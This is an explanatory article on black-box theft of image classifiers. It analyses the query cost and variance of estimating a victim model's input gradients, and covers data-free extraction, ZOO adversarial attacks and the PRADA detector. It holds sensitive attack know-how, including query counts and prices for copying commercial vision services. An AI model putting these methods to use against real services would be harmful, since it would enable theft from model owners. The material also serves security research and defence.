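# Why pixel-level gradient estimation needs many queries and is easily disrupted by defences in black-box model stealing

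## Model stealing, queries and input gradients

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model without being able to see inside it. Companies sell access to image classifiers over the internet. A customer sends a picture and gets back the classifier's output, while the network stays on the company's servers. An attacker who sends enough pictures and keeps the outputs can train a second network, the *clone*, to behave like the original, the *victim model*. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives. One is theft, where the attacker wants free use of a model that was expensive to build. The other is reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the clone to prepare further attacks, such as images with tiny changes that make the victim misclassify them.

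Most attackers use only the victim model's outputs. Some also try to estimate its input gradients, which the service does not provide and which describe how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* that estimating these pixel by pixel takes very many queries, has high variance and is easily disrupted by defences. How far they are right depends a good deal on what the attacker wants the estimates for.

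### Queries, answers and scores

A *query* is one input that the attacker sends to the victim. The input is a list of $d$ pixel brightness values. A colour image has three values per pixel, so $d$ = 3,072 for a 32×32 image and $d$ = 150,528 for a 224×224 image. The victim's final step, called softmax, turns the raw class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A *soft label* is the full list of class probabilities returned by a service, while a *hard label* is only the name of the winning class. Zhao and colleagues also run experiments that they call "hard label", which is an unusual use of the term because the victim returns the winning class together with its probability. Having that probability matters greatly when measuring small changes, because changing a pixel changes the probability but hardly ever changes the winning class.

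The *query budget* is the total number of inputs the attacker may send. It is usually the tightest limit on an attack, because services charge by the query and can watch for odd traffic. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), which compares 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, warns that a published budget is only an upper limit, because the clone may have stopped improving long before the attacker reached it.

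Two scores measure how good the clone is. *Test accuracy* is the share of test images that the clone classifies correctly. *Agreement*, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which the clone and the victim name the same class, right or wrong. Suppose the victim classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. A perfect copy has 80% accuracy and 100% agreement, while a clone that classified every image correctly would have 100% accuracy and 80% agreement. A thief would prefer the second clone, but the first is better for reconnaissance because it repeats the victim's mistakes.

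### A classifier with two pixels

Take a classifier for pictures of two grey pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, with the classes "cat" and "dog". Its probability for "cat" is

$$f(x) = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For the picture (0.8, 0.6) the sum in the brackets is 1.0, and the probability of "cat" is 0.731. The *input gradient*, written $g$, lists the rate at which this output changes with each pixel. For a function of this form the rates are $f(1-f)$ times the weights, so

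$$g = 0.731 \times 0.269 \times (2, -1) = (0.393, -0.197).$$

Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the probability of "cat" by about 0.0039, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.0020. The hard label stays "cat" in both cases, so an attacker who saw only hard labels would estimate both rates of change as zero. A classifier with many classes has a list of these rates, one per pixel, for each output. The table of all these lists is its Jacobian.

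Training the clone uses a different gradient, the *parameter gradient*, which lists the rates at which the loss changes with each of the clone's weights. Suppose the attacker starts with a clone of the same form but with the weights (1, 1). The clone gives the picture a probability of 0.802, where the victim gave 0.731. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, measures this gap, and its parameter gradient is $(0.802 - 0.731) \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.057, 0.043)$. Training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights, then repeats the process with the next picture. The attacker needs only the victim's answer of 0.731 to compute the parameter gradient, because the other numbers come from the attacker's own computer. The victim's input gradient, however, depends on the victim's weights, 2 and −1, which the attacker does not have. In a real network the two gradients also differ in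 length, since the input gradient has an entry for each input value and the parameter gradient has one for each of the clone's weights, often millions.

### What answers alone can do

That training step needed only ordinary answers from the victim, and these are enough for a complete attack. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assumed an attacker who sees only "image in, predictions out", queries a set of images and trains the clone on the resulting pairs of image and prediction. The attack worked well even with random images from a different source than the victim's training data, and with a clone whose architecture differed from the victim's. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service at as little as $30. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the attacker in such cases gains little from the victim beyond labels for the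 images.

The victim's input gradient is useful because it can reveal weights that a single answer leaves undetermined. In the toy example, a clone with the weights (0.5, 1) returns the same 0.731 as the victim for the picture (0.8, 0.6). The parameter gradient there is zero, so further training on that picture changes nothing. But the clone's input gradient is (0.098, 0.197), so brightening the second pixel makes "cat" more likely, whereas in the victim it makes "cat" less likely. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit that one answer, but dividing the victim's gradient $g$ by $f(1-f)$ gives its actual weights, (2, −1). Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) use the same formula in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* for a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. One gradient and one answer identify that model, whereas answers alone would take 784 queries.

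A second ordinary answer, at a suitably different picture, would have settled the toy case too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, turn this observation into a general result. Write $\hat f$ for the clone, add random noise $\xi$ of size $s$ to the picture, and average the squared gap between victim and clone over the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-\hat f(x+\xi))^2\big] \approx (f(x)-\hat f(x))^2 + s^2\,\lVert \nabla f(x)-\nabla \hat f(x)\rVert^2.$$

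Close to $x$ both functions are nearly straight, so noise changes the gap between them in proportion to the difference between their gradients. When the gap is squared and averaged over the noise, the mixed term disappears because the noise averages to zero. This leaves the squared gap at $x$ and a term that depends on the squared gradient difference. For the toy clone the first term is zero and, with noise of size 0.1, the second is about 0.0024, which is small but still something training can reduce. A clone that learns to match soft labels on slightly noisy pictures is therefore matching gradients without anyone computing them, so an attacker can choose whether to use queries to estimate gradients directly.

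### Two uses for the victim's gradient

Attackers who make that choice do so for one of two purposes.

Input gradients can give the clone an extra target at each real image. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proposed training a network on a function's derivatives as well as its values wherever the derivatives are available. Milli and colleagues later did this to copy classifiers. Their clone minimised the squared distance between its own input gradient and the victim's, plus a weighted term for the answers. On handwritten digits, a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks, the reduction was only about tenfold.

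These ratios are impressive, but the victim model in the experiments returned its gradients directly, as a service might if it explained its decisions to customers. An attacker who has to estimate each gradient from ordinary answers needs far more queries. In an appendix, Milli and colleagues replace each gradient with $d$ ordinary queries. At that rate, the 10 gradients for digits take 7,840 queries, nearly eight times the 1,000 that did the same job without any gradient, and the 100 gradients for CIFAR-10 take 307,200. Zhao and colleagues accept many queries per image because they assume that good real images are the scarce resource and want to get as much as possible out of each one.

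The other purpose is to steer a generator. In *data-free extraction* the attacker has no real images to train on, and a second network, the generator, turns random numbers into query pictures. The clone learns to agree with the victim on those pictures. The generator learns to produce pictures on which the two still disagree, since they are the ones with something left to teach. Adjusting the generator's weights $\varphi$ takes the chain rule. If $L$ is the disagreement and $x$ the picture,

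$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}.$$

The attacker owns the generator and can compute the last factor exactly. The factor before it depends on the input gradients of both the clone and the victim. The attacker can compute the clone's gradient directly but not the victim's, so methods such as MAZE and DFME estimate the victim's from queries.

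In the toy case, the victim and the clone with weights (0.5, 1) give the same output at (0.8, 0.6), so the clone learns nothing from querying that picture. The victim's gradient minus the clone's is (0.295, −0.393), so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second makes their outputs differ. At (0.86, 0.52), the victim returns 0.769 and the clone 0.721, so the clone can learn from this query.

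An attacker can use a generator without estimating the gradient. *Black-Box Ripper* (2020), for example, searches for useful generated pictures with an evolutionary algorithm. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports that the clone's accuracy tends to swing up and down during such attacks, probably because the generated pictures keep changing. An attacker without real test images cannot tell which version of the clone to keep.

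When the gradient is a training target, the clone learns any error in it directly. When the gradient steers a generator, an error makes the generated picture less useful, but the victim still labels that picture as it would any other. The number of queries also differs. An attacker can measure the gradient at a real image once and store it, whereas a generator needs fresh measurements at every update because both its pictures and the clone have changed.

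### Jacobian-based augmentation

An older method has "Jacobian" in its name but doesn't use the victim's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes a victim that returns only hard labels. The attacker labels a small set of images by querying the victim and trains a first clone on them. For each image, the attacker then computes the *clone's* input gradient for the class the victim assigned, and moves each pixel by a fixed step, up or down according to the gradient's sign. The attacker queries the victim for labels on the new images, trains the clone again on the larger set, and repeats the process. The clone's gradient requires no queries because the attacker can compute it exactly on their own machine.

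With the toy clone, both signs are positive, so a step of 0.1 moves the input from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.7). Following the victim's gradient would have darkened the second pixel. A poor clone can therefore give poor directions, though Papernot and colleagues observed that their clones' gradients correlated with the victim's.

In one test by Papernot and colleagues, the attack began with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, and the training set grew to 6,400 images. The clone reached 67% accuracy, or 81% when the starting set was 150 standard test images. The victim, a commercial service, had about 95%. *D-ADD* (2025) also describes clones from this family of attacks as much less accurate than those from other attacks. This is unsurprising, because Papernot and colleagues designed the method for reconnaissance, to trace the victim's decision boundaries with few queries.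 A defence that stops Jacobian-based augmentation does not necessarily stop an attacker from estimating the victim's gradient, because the two methods send the victim different images.

### The claim and its three premises

Few attacks estimate the victim's gradient. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the data the attacker holds and by the output the victim returns. Their gradient category covers only gradients that a service returns as explanations, so methods that estimate a gradient from probabilities count as soft-label attacks, mostly data-free ones. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025; a different Zhao) make gradient-based attacks one of five families, with separate subtypes for stealing shared gradients and estimating unshared ones. However, they list MAZE both there and under data-free attacks. Their general formula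 for the family also compares parameter gradients, although the estimation methods they describe measure input gradients.

Query budgets in the field are small compared with what pixel-level estimation needs. Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, although data-free attacks usually need millions. One query for each input value of a single 224×224 colour image would take about 150,000 queries, three times that number.

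Zhao, Deng and colleagues write, "Pixel-level gradient estimation requires extensive query volume and is susceptible to defenses". They add that estimating sample gradients, their term for input gradients at real images, "has a significant variance". They give these problems as the reason for their own method, which measures gradients over whole image regions. Each of the three claims could be true without the others.

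Zhao and colleagues say that estimating the pixel-level gradient of one image takes more than a hundred thousand queries, which fits the 150,528 input values of a 224×224 image. Elsewhere in the same paper they give $10^6$, which is too high for an image of that size.

*High variance* is less clear, because it can refer to two problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Zhao and colleagues blame "certain specific or redundant neurons", which would make the gradient itself erratic even if the attacker could compute it exactly. The estimate also varies when an attacker saves queries by testing a few random directions instead of every pixel, because it then depends on which directions were chosen.

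The claim that defences easily disrupt pixel-level gradient estimation rests mainly on PRADA, a detector that examines the distances between a customer's queries. Images that differ very slightly in one pixel are abnormally close together, and PRADA could detect all such queries in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. A service can also defend itself without detecting anyone, by rounding or distorting the probabilities it returns. This interferes with the small difference between two answers that the attacker uses to compute the gradient.

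## Measuring a gradient one pixel at a time

To find how fast an output changes with one pixel, an attacker can send the image, send it again with that pixel slightly brighter, and divide the difference between the answers by the size of the step. This is the *forward difference*:

$$g_i \approx \frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x)}{h}.$$

Here $f$ is one of the victim's outputs and $h$ is the step size. The vector $e_i$ is all zeros except for a one in position $i$, so $x+h\,e_i$ is the image $x$ with $h$ added to its $i$-th value. Zhao and colleagues use this formula with a step size of 0.00001.

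The two-pixel classifier gives the picture (0.8, 0.6) a "cat" probability of 0.73106. If the attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.01, the probability rises to 0.73497, and the estimate is 0.00391 / 0.01 = 0.391. The true rate is 0.393. The estimate is slightly off because the output follows a curve, and its slope changes a little between the two pictures. Writing $f_{ii}$ for the rate at which the slope itself changes,

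$$f(x+h\,e_i) = f(x) + h\,g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 f_{ii} + \dots$$

Subtracting $f(x)$ and dividing by $h$ leaves an error of about $\tfrac{1}{2}h f_{ii}$, which shrinks in proportion to the step. The *central difference* steps both ways from the image:

$$g_i \approx \frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}.$$

The $h^2$ term is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the step. In the example, darkening the first pixel by 0.01 gives 0.72711, and the central estimate is 0.393, correct to three decimals.

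### What the queries cost

All the forward differences for an image use the same $f(x)$, so the full gradient takes $d+1$ queries. Central differences need two new queries for every input value, or $2d$ in total. A 32×32 colour image therefore takes 3,073 queries with forward differences or 6,144 with central differences, and a 224×224 one takes 150,529 or 301,056. As long as the service returns exact probabilities, the attacker can make the forward difference more accurate by taking a smaller step, so $d+1$ is the fairer estimate of how many queries a gradient needs.

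The number of classes doesn't affect these counts. When the attacker changes one pixel, a single soft label shows how the probabilities of all the classes moved. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the same 150,529 queries give 200 gradients, one for each species. An attacker who wants the gradient of a loss can compute the loss from each soft label, without extra queries. If the service returns only the winning class and its probability, the attacker gets only the gradient for that class.

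An attacker who wants the gradient at each of 10,000 images of 224×224 pixels needs 1,505,290,000 queries. The prices that two large cloud companies publish for image labelling give an idea of the bill. In AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, as of July 2026, the price of a label request starts at $0.001 and falls in stages to $0.00025 for every image beyond 35 million in a month. Google Cloud charges $1.50 per thousand images after the first thousand in a month and $1.00 per thousand beyond five million, according to its *Cloud Vision pricing* as of September 2025.

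| What the attacker buys in one month | Queries | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers for 10,000 images | 10,000 | $10 | $13.50 |
| Gradient at one 224×224 image | 150,529 | $151 | $224 |
| Gradients at 10,000 32×32 images | 30,730,000 | $19,600 | $33,200 |
| Gradients at 10,000 224×224 images | 1,505,290,000 | $390,000 | $1.51 million |

The bottom row is optimistic for the attacker, who would have to send about 580 images a second continuously to finish within a month. Spreading the queries evenly over a year would raise the AWS bill to about $538,000, because fewer would qualify for the cheapest rate. A company could afford these sums, but Orekondy and colleagues' copy cost only about $30.

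Data-free attacks also need far fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel gradient estimation. Zhao and colleagues ran five of them, without real images, against classifiers of bird species and indoor scenes, and each needed between 1.6 and 5.8 million queries. That many queries would be enough to estimate gradients pixel by pixel for only 11 to 38 images of 224×224 pixels.

### Why fewer measurements leave a gap

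One query per pixel looks wasteful. An attacker might hope to change many pixels at once and work out their separate effects afterwards. There is a simple argument that this cannot save queries unless the attacker knows something more about the gradient. It has four premises:

1. Close to $x$, the output is almost a straight-line function of the image. A small step $h$ in a direction $u$ therefore changes it by about $h\,(u\cdot g)$, where $u\cdot g$ multiplies the matching entries of $u$ and $g$ and adds up the results.
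2. Each new query therefore gives the attacker one equation about the gradient of a given output.
3. Fewer than $d$ such equations cannot fix $d$ unknowns. Some direction $v$ is always perpendicular to every direction the attacker tried, and adding any multiple of $v$ to $g$ leaves all the measurements unchanged.
4. The attacker knows nothing else about $g$.

The measurements therefore determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the directions the attacker tried. The rest could be anything, so the error can't be bounded in general.

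In the two-pixel case, suppose the attacker brightens both pixels together and finds that the "cat" probability rises at a rate of about 0.2. The true gradient, roughly (0.4, −0.2), fits this measurement, but so do (0.2, 0) and (−0.8, 1), and the last has the wrong sign for both pixels.

The directions need not be single pixels. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that any $d$ directions will do if none of them is a combination of the others, but that with fewer than $d$, a method of this kind cannot guarantee any accuracy in general. Choosing each direction based on earlier answers does not help, because the attacker still has too few equations.

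The first three premises are hard to dispute when the steps are small and the answers exact. The fourth is much weaker, because the gradient of a trained classifier is not an arbitrary list of numbers. Neighbouring pixels may have similar effects, which is what Zhao and colleagues rely on when they move a whole superpixel at once. An attacker may also settle for less than the full gradient, such as an estimate from a few random directions that is right only on average. An attacker therefore needs $d+1$ queries to get the full gradient without assuming anything about it, and methods that use fewer must either make such an assumption or accept less than the full gradient.

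### History: ZOO and adversarial images

The same query requirement arose in a 2017 attack that aimed to fool a classifier without copying it. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used central differences to alter an image gradually until the victim misclassified it. One victim, Inception-v3, took 299×299 colour images with 268,203 input values, so a single full gradient would have needed 536,406 queries. Such an attack can take hundreds of steps, with a new gradient at each.

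Chen and colleagues did not measure the full gradient at once. Their method picked 128 values at a time, estimated the gradient for only those values and adjusted them before moving to another batch. For large images, it also searched for a 32×32-pixel pattern of changes and enlarged it to cover the whole image, which cut the number of values to adjust from 268,203 to 3,072. For harder images, it refined the pattern in stages and concentrated on the regions that had changed most so far.

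With the coarse pattern alone, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. It estimated at most 192,000 rates per image, which is fewer than the number of input values but still requires up to 384,000 queries at two per rate. Making the network classify a bagel as a grand piano was much harder. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, and it failed altogether without the staged refinement.

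Measuring the victim's gradients directly worked much better than using a clone's. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues made the victim return a wrong class of their choice in 96.8% of attempts. Adversarial images built on a clone, which they trained with Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based augmentation, succeeded in at most 11.5% of attempts.

These shortcuts suit an attacker who is changing one image and can see from the victim's next output whether the last change helped. A missing or wrong rate does little harm, since the attacker can correct the image in a later round. An attacker who stores a gradient as a training target for a clone cannot correct errors this way.

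### When the service supplies the gradient

Some services deliberately return gradients as explanations. A customer who wants to know why a classifier chose "cat" can get a map of how strongly each pixel affected the decision, and the simplest such map is the input gradient itself. One query then gives the attacker all $d$ rates. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, argue that the term "black-box" understates what such a service reveals, even though the model's weights stay secret. Attacks on these services show what an attacker could do if gradients required no extra queries, and so how many of the usual queries are spent estimating them.

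Milli and colleagues answered this exactly for a small type of network, with one layer of $k$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \max(A_i\cdot x,\,0).$$

Each hidden unit is either on or off. While no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the image, and its gradient is the sum of the vectors $w_iA_i$ for the units that are on. When one unit switches, the gradient jumps by that unit's vector. If the gradient is (3, 1) on one side of the jump and (1, 2) on the other, the unit's vector is (2, −1) or its negative. Milli and colleagues' algorithm finds the jumps along a random line through the input space by repeatedly halving the interval, then uses the model's ordinary outputs to determine the signs.

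They proved that, with high probability, this recovers a network with exactly the same outputs. The number of queries grows as $k \log k$, however many pixels the images have. The proof assumes that no hidden unit's weight vector is a combination of the others, which rules out networks with more hidden units than input values. An algorithm could hardly use many fewer queries, because the network has $dk+k$ weights and each gradient query returns about $d$ numbers.

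Milli and colleagues also proved that the algorithm works with forward differences, which are exact when the step is small enough to stay on one straight piece of the function. But the number of queries then grows as $dk\log k$, a factor of $d$ more than when the gradients are given. A later paper, *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021), drops the assumption about weight vectors and proves that ordinary answers are enough to learn a close approximation of any network with one such hidden layer, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with $d$ and $k$.

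The formula also shows why the attacker may not need 1.5 billion queries. A network with 100 hidden units that takes 224×224 colour images has about 15 million weights, while its gradients at 10,000 images contain 1.5 billion numbers, a hundred times as many. Those gradients are all sums of the same 100 vectors, so measuring each one from scratch recovers the same information repeatedly. An attacker who knew how to use that structure could use far fewer queries. Milli and colleagues proved this only for networks with one hidden layer and left deeper networks as an open question.

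Their experiments with larger networks also included a case where estimating gradients might be worthwhile. When the attacker had no real digits and queried random noise instead, 10 gradient queries gave a small convolutional clone 84% accuracy on real digits. With ordinary answers, the clone needed 10,000 queries to learn anything, and even then it reached only 71%. Estimating those 10 gradients would take fewer than 8,000 queries, so if the estimates were as good as the exact gradients, the attacker would get a better clone with fewer queries. With real digits, ordinary answers were a much more efficient use of queries, so pixel-by-pixel estimation looks least wasteful when the attacker's images are poor.

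Attackers in data-free extraction normally work with poor images. In *MEGEX*, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) tested data-free extraction on a victim that returned the gradient of every class probability along with its answer. They took an existing attack, DFME, and replaced its estimated gradients with the exact ones from the victim.

DFME and MEGEX both use five queries to train the clone for every query that trains the generator. DFME adds one more to estimate the gradient along a single random direction, making seven in all, while MEGEX needs only six. MAZE, which tries ten directions, needs 16. Forward differences over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would need 3,078, or 513 times as many as MEGEX. Miura and colleagues used batches of 256 images and a budget of 20 million queries. That allows about 13,000 rounds of MEGEX or 11,000 of DFME, but only 25 rounds of pixel-by-pixel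 estimation. No generator could learn much in 25 rounds, so data-free attacks don't measure gradients this way.

With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, MEGEX produced a clone with 92.3% accuracy, close to the victim's 95.5%, while DFME's clone reached 80.6%. The gap was wider after one million queries, when MEGEX's clone had 72.1% accuracy and DFME's had 33.6%. DFME's inventors had reported 88.1%, which is higher than Miura and colleagues got when they ran it but still lower than MEGEX's result. In later results that Oksuz and colleagues summarise, MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to match what DFME achieved with 20 million.

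Only one in seven of DFME's queries is used to estimate gradients, so skipping those queries explains little of that eightfold saving. The remaining factor of nearly seven must come from the exact gradient guiding the generator better than an estimate from one direction, which leaves DFME needing many more rounds.

Exact gradients do not always help. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, both attacks reached 92.5% with two million queries, probably because the task was easy enough for rough estimates to be sufficient. With another loss function on CIFAR-10, both reached only 72.1%. Miura and colleagues think the gradients of that loss were too small to train the generator well, even when their direction was exactly right.

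## Random directions and the variance they bring

The random directions in DFME and MAZE are patterns that change all the pixels at once. The attacker records how much the output moves along each one and turns the results into a gradient with a form of the *random-direction estimator*:

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+h\,u_i)-f(x)}{h}\,u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, a list of $d$ positive and negative numbers whose squares add up to one. The fraction is a finite difference along $u_i$, and for a small step it equals $u_i\cdot g$. Multiplying this number by $u_i$ gives a list with one entry for each input value. An estimate from $m$ directions takes $m+1$ queries.

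In the two-pixel classifier, the true gradient at (0.8, 0.6) is (0.393, −0.197). If the attacker randomly picks the direction (0.6, 0.8), the output rises along it at a rate of 0.0786, so the estimate is 2 × 0.0786 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.094, 0.126), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. With the direction (0.8, −0.6), the rate is 0.4325 and the estimate is (0.692, −0.519). Both signs are right, but both entries are much too large in magnitude. The average of the two estimates is (0.393, −0.197), which is exactly the gradient.

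### Why the estimate is right on average

Two directions gave a perfect answer only because they were perpendicular. But the average over all possible directions is always the true gradient, for any number of pixels. To see why, take a single direction $u$ with entries $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and let the step shrink. Entry $j$ of the estimate is then

$$d\,(u_1g_1+u_2g_2+\dots+u_dg_d)\,u_j.$$

Products of two different entries, such as $u_1u_2$, average to zero, because flipping the sign of $u_1$ gives an equally likely direction. The squares $u_1^2, u_2^2, \dots$ all have the same average and add up to one, so that average is $1/d$. Only the term with $u_j^2$ remains, and the estimator's factor $d$ cancels the $1/d$ to give $d\times g_j/d = g_j$.

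With a larger step, the average differs slightly from the gradient of $f$. It is instead the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, whose value at each point is the average of $f$ over a ball of radius $h$ around that point, as Farzin, Pun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation*. An attacker who receives exact probabilities can make this blur as small as they like.

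### How far off a single estimate is

*Variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the average of all estimates, which here is $g$. For one direction and a small step, the derivation takes four steps:

1. The estimate is $\hat g = d\,(u\cdot g)\,u$.
2. Since $u$ has length one, the squared length of the estimate is $d^2(u\cdot g)^2$.
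3. The average of $(u\cdot g)^2$ is $\lVert g\rVert^2/d$, by the same cancellation as above. The average squared length is therefore $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2$.
4. The variance is the average squared length minus the squared length of the average, or $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert g\rVert^2=(d-1)\lVert g\rVert^2$.

If the attacker picks $m$ directions independently, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average is $m$ times smaller:

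$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=\frac{(d-1)\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{m}.$$

The square root of this is the root-mean-square error, $\sqrt{(d-1)/m}$ times the length of the gradient. In the toy case with one direction, it equals one gradient length, or 0.44, and both estimates above are off by that amount. Still with one direction, the error is 55 gradient lengths for a 32×32 colour image and 388 for a 224×224 one.

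Much of this error is in the estimate's length. A one-direction estimate is typically $\sqrt d$ times too long, and an attacker can shrink it, but that doesn't improve its direction. The cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a one-direction estimate, the cosine with the true gradient is $|u\cdot g|/\lVert g\rVert$, and its root-mean-square value is $1/\sqrt d$. That is 0.018 for $d$ = 3,072 and 0.0026 for $d$ = 150,528, which correspond to angles of about 89.0 and 89.85 degrees, so almost all of the estimate is perpendicular to the gradient. The estimate never points against the gradient, because if the output falls along $u$, the negative difference reverses $u$.

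Choosing the random directions differently does not help much. Ma and Huang (2025) proved in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* that, with one direction and a very small step, no distribution of directions that keeps the estimate right on average can bring its variance below $(d-1)\lVert g\rVert^2$. Points on the sphere reach this minimum, as do patterns that move every pixel up or down by the same amount, and picking one pixel at random and multiplying its rate by $d$. Gaussian directions, whose entries come independently from a bell curve, are popular but slightly worse. Their factor is $d+1$, according to a formula in *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026).

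Ma and Huang also found a less familiar group of directions that attain the minimum variance, in which $u\cdot g$ always has the same magnitude. Their total variance is the same, but they give more accurate estimates of the gradient's largest entries. Choosing these directions requires knowing the gradient, so in practice Ma and Huang use a rough estimate of it.

### Perpendicular directions

Independent directions overlap, so the attacker partly measures the same thing twice. Feng and Wang (2022), in *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators*, avoid this by picking random directions that are all perpendicular to one another. This changes the derivation in one place. The $m$ separate estimates are now perpendicular too, so the squared length of their sum is just the sum of their squared lengths. Each of these averages $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the average of the $m$ estimates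 has a mean squared length of $d\,\lVert g\rVert^2/m$. Subtracting $\lVert g\rVert^2$ as before leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2=\Big(\frac{d}{m}-1\Big)\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

At $m=d$ this is zero, because the attacker has measured the slope along a complete set of axes. Their tilt relative to the pixels makes no difference.

The gain over independent directions is a factor of $(d-m)/(d-1)$. Pollsters use the same correction when they question a large share of a small population without asking anyone twice. It hardly matters when the sample is small, as the figures for a 32×32 colour image show:

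| Directions | Error, independent | Error, perpendicular | Cosine, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 1,536 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 12,284 | 0.5 | not possible | 0.89 |

The errors are root-mean-square values, given as multiples of the gradient's length, and the cosines are typical values. Making MAZE's ten random directions exactly perpendicular would barely improve the estimate, because ten random directions in 3,072 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

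With 3,072 independent directions, the error is still a full gradient length, which is no better than guessing zero for every pixel, although the direction of the estimate is by then quite informative. Halving this error takes about $4d$ independent directions, or 12,284 for this image and 602,108 for a 224×224 one. Measuring every pixel separately would take a quarter as many queries and leave no sampling error. If the directions are perpendicular, 3,072 of them give the gradient exactly for the smaller image, and $0.8d$, or about 2,460, bring the error down to half a gradient length.

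Feng and Wang checked their formula on a function with 500 inputs, using every number of directions from 1 to 500. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curve, including the steep drop at the end. With all 500 directions, random axes were more accurate than measuring one input at a time with central differences. At a step of 0.001, the error was 0.000000029 with random axes and 0.0000037 with single inputs, which is more than 100 times larger. This probably has to do with the test function, in which nearly every input acts separately. A step along a random axis is spread over all 500 inputs, so each moves only slightly and the function's curvature matters less. When the answers are exact, an attacker can get the same benefit by taking smaller steps.

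### Averaging and solving

Part of the error with independent random directions comes from how the estimator combines its measurements. Measurements along $d$ such directions almost certainly give enough equations to solve for the gradient $g$, but the random-direction estimator instead multiplies each measured rate by its direction and averages the results. This would give the same answer only if the directions were perpendicular. Berahas and colleagues show that the resulting error remains even when the step shrinks to zero.

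They also worked out how many directions the averaging method needs to match finite differences. They required an error below a fraction $\theta$ of the gradient's length, with at most a chance $p$ of failure. For directions on the sphere, a simplified version of their sufficient number is roughly

$$\frac{24\,d}{\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{d+1}{p},$$

plus smaller terms. Their more detailed formula is several times lower. For a 32×32 colour image, an error of at most half and a 10% chance of failure, it gives about 890,000 directions, or 290 for every input value.

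That many directions are enough, but far fewer may do. Berahas and colleagues proved that more than $(1-2\sqrt p)(d+1)/\theta^2$ Gaussian directions are needed. With the same requirements, this lower bound is about 4,500, already more than the 3,072 steps of pixel-by-pixel measurement, and they consider it weak. In their simulation of a linear function with 32 inputs, 128 directions ($4d$) met the half-length target only about half the time.

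For images, the true number is probably close to $4d$ as well. The formulas that Berahas and colleagues derive for a linear function imply that, with 3,072 inputs and $4d$ Gaussian directions (about 12,300), the squared error typically differs from its average by only about 3%. An attacker would therefore almost always miss the target with noticeably fewer directions and almost always meet it with noticeably more. The figure of 890,000 is so much higher mainly because the proof behind it is cautious.

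Berahas and colleagues then compared the methods at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions. The table gives the share of points where the error was below half the gradient's length, with exact function values and a step of 0.00001:

| Method | $d$ directions | $2d$ | $4d$ | $8d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | 95% | – | – | – |
| Random directions, solved as equations | 91% | – | – | – |
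| Random directions on the sphere, averaged | 12% | 28% | 67% | 94% |
| Gaussian directions, averaged | 6% | 15% | 50% | 84% |

Averaging needed about eight times as many directions to do as well as finite differences. Solving the equations recovered nearly all of the loss without any extra measurements. But random directions, unlike perpendicular ones, sometimes nearly coincide, and solving then magnifies any error from the function's curvature. With a step of 0.01, the share fell to 28% for solving and 43% for one input at a time.

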